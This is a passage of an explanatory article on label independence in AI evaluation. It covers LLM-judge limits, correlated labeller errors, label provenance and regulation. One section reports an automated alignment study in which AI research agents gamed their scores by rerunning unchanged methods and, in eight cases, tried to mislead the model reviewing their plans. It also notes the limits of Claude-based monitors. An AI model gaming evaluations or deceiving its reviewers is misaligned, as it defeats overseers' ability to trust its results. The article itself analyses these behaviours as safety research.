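*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own evaluation. It measures how well AI judges assess code quality in 54 cases, but human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is with that model rather than with the experts.

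Blinded experts can still be wrong. Lee and colleagues define a correct answer as one that people judge to be correct, so their method estimates how the experts would have judged the full set. If the experts overlook a fifth of the flaws, the corrected rate will be too low. The corrections also fix only the overall rate. In the example, the judge missed about 4,000 flawed rationales among the 100,000, and a developer who knows this still can't tell which ones to remove from the training data.

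### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers use judges to save on expert labels, and there is a limit to how much they can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered corrections that are unbiased, meaning right on average. They showed that the most a judge can do is multiply the value of the human labels by

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the rationale example, ρ² is about 0.32, so the limit is 1.47. With the best possible correction and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 2,000 expert labels would do the work of about 2,900.

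They then proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. The multiplier is then at most 2, so such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. For example, if a model and its judge are each right 95% of the time, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so its verdicts are a poor guide to where the model went wrong.

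The proof applies when each verdict is either right or wrong, the audit sample is random, and the correction doesn't try to predict which questions the judge will get wrong. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit only for prediction-powered inference. The limit is higher when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the multiplier can reach 4. Judges can therefore save more on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

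In experiments with two benchmarks, the multiplier was often well below 2. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit follows from the mathematics, so it applies to newer models too.

A judge model's high agreement with human experts doesn't guarantee that it will reduce the number of expert labels needed. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge rejects 5% of its answers at random, the judge will agree with the experts 90.5% of the time while providing no information about which answers are right. On yes-or-no questions, a judge can even rank models backwards. If every model correctly answers all the questions the judge would, plus some others, the judge counts those additional correct answers as mistakes, so better models score lower.

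### Labellers that make different mistakes

A second labeller adds information if it finds things the first one misses. In the trauma study, radiologists found 33% of pneumothoraces and the AI found 39%, but together they found 46%. For rib fractures, counting those reported by either one raised sensitivity from 32% for the radiologists alone to 49%, but lowered specificity from 99% to 92%.

The gain would have been larger if their mistakes had been unrelated. Both missed the same 93 of the 171 pneumothoraces that the AI processed, compared with about 70 expected by chance, probably in part because some were barely visible on the X-ray.

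Language models from different companies also share some mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models from four providers. Three preferred longer answers, one preferred shorter ones, and one had little preference, so a mixed panel could cancel out some of the length bias. But all five preferred certain styles to some degree, and this was the largest bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several. Both papers include models that are now well out of date, so the size of each bias may have changed.

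Measures such as CAPA can help a developer choose judges whose mistakes overlap less, but they only work on questions with known answers. Looking for disagreement among a panel of different models is an easy way to find cases that need human attention. It can't replace the audit sample, because models that make the same mistake won't disagree.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

If two of five radiologists see edema, a developer can store 0.4 as the label instead of "no edema". The later model then learns that such films are ambiguous, and a test can give partial credit for either answer.

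Duggan and colleagues provide some evidence that the doubt is real and not just carelessness. When radiologists still disagreed about a nodule after the first round of discussion, many of the disagreements ended in "hedge" rather than yes or no, even after they discussed it further. A yes-or-no label would misrepresent what the experts concluded in those cases.

Storing votes requires several radiologists to read every film, and a handful of votes gives only a rough probability. If radiologists in general are evenly split on a film, five of them will still all agree about one time in 16. The two corrections also make little use of stored votes so far. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling their differences, and leave disagreement to future work.

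### Records of where labels came from

None of these safeguards works for long if independent labels get mixed up with model-made ones. A useful record includes who or what produced each label, which version of the model was involved, whether the reader saw the model's output, and what the reader changed.

Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend storing outlines in DICOM SEG, a standard medical format, with clear file names and the same software version for everyone. The format has a field for whether an outline is manual, automatic or a combination of the two. Filling it in takes almost no effort, and users of CheXmask would have been able to see from it that a model drew the outlines.

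Records also make other remedies possible. Mixing real reports into each round of training prevented much of the damage in He and colleagues' experiment, but developers can do this only if they know which reports are real. However, an accurate record can still mislead. "Labelled by a radiologist" is true even of a report that a radiologist wrote with an AI's marks on the screen, so developers who collect reports from hospitals also need to know which AI tools each hospital was using at the time.

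Records can also show whether a developer has already used a test set. Even a set labeled entirely by people becomes less independent each time the developer uses its scores to choose between models, because those choices gradually favor models that suit that particular test.

### A test case from automated alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide unusually direct evidence of how much a held-out test matters. They had AI agents, powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of unwanted behavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to malicious requests. For each one, the agents proposed and tried training methods, using scores on three to five benchmarks to decide what to try next.

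For each behavior, the researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents, and the operating system blocked access to its data. The top-ranked method outperformed the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. But when the researchers let a team of agents optimize for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. That benchmark tested resistance to instructions hidden in documents, and the winning method closed 71% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two similar benchmarks that the team hadn't used, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

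The hidden benchmarks were independent to varying degrees. The hidden test for flattery came from a different dataset, while the one for power seeking used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimized for. Chen and colleagues also used the hidden scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so the fairest test of those methods is a later one, in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke the unwanted behavior. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

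However, Claude models had several roles in the study. Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge in the conversations. Bad behavior that Claude models overlook could have passed all of these checks. The risk is lower because the small models came from other developers, the agents were not allowed to train them on Claude's writing, and some of the benchmarks used fixed scoring rules instead of a judge.

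In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model from the same family. Sonnet 5 used scores from the AI auditor to choose among more than 50 attempts. The best attempt scored 65% on that measure, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmarks, because Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

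The researchers' Claude-based monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though it may have missed others. In most of the 39, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result.

The measures of side effects were independent but not very sensitive. All ten winning methods had passed a check on general ability, yet their instruction-following scores fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check used so few questions that it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

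The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose an idea but could not test and improve it. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods, but they limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. An agent has nothing to optimize when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. The study therefore supports using AI researchers where independent tests already exist, but people still have to build those tests.

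### What regulators ask for

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that the labelling of AI medical devices describe the training and test data, including the criteria or expertise behind the reference standard for each. It also recommends that the labelling give performance with confidence intervals, break it down by important patient groups, and list known limitations. A buyer could then tell whether a device's sensitivity was measured against CT or against another reading of the same X-ray. To judge whether the test was circular, the buyer would also need to know whether the experts who set the reference standard had seen a model's output.

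These are recommendations, not legal requirements. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a planned final version on the second of its two priority lists.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

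The wording of Article 15 may also leave a gap. Many medical models don't change after release. If a developer trains a separate successor on hospital records that the first model has influenced, the same loop occurs even though neither model has continued to learn on the market.
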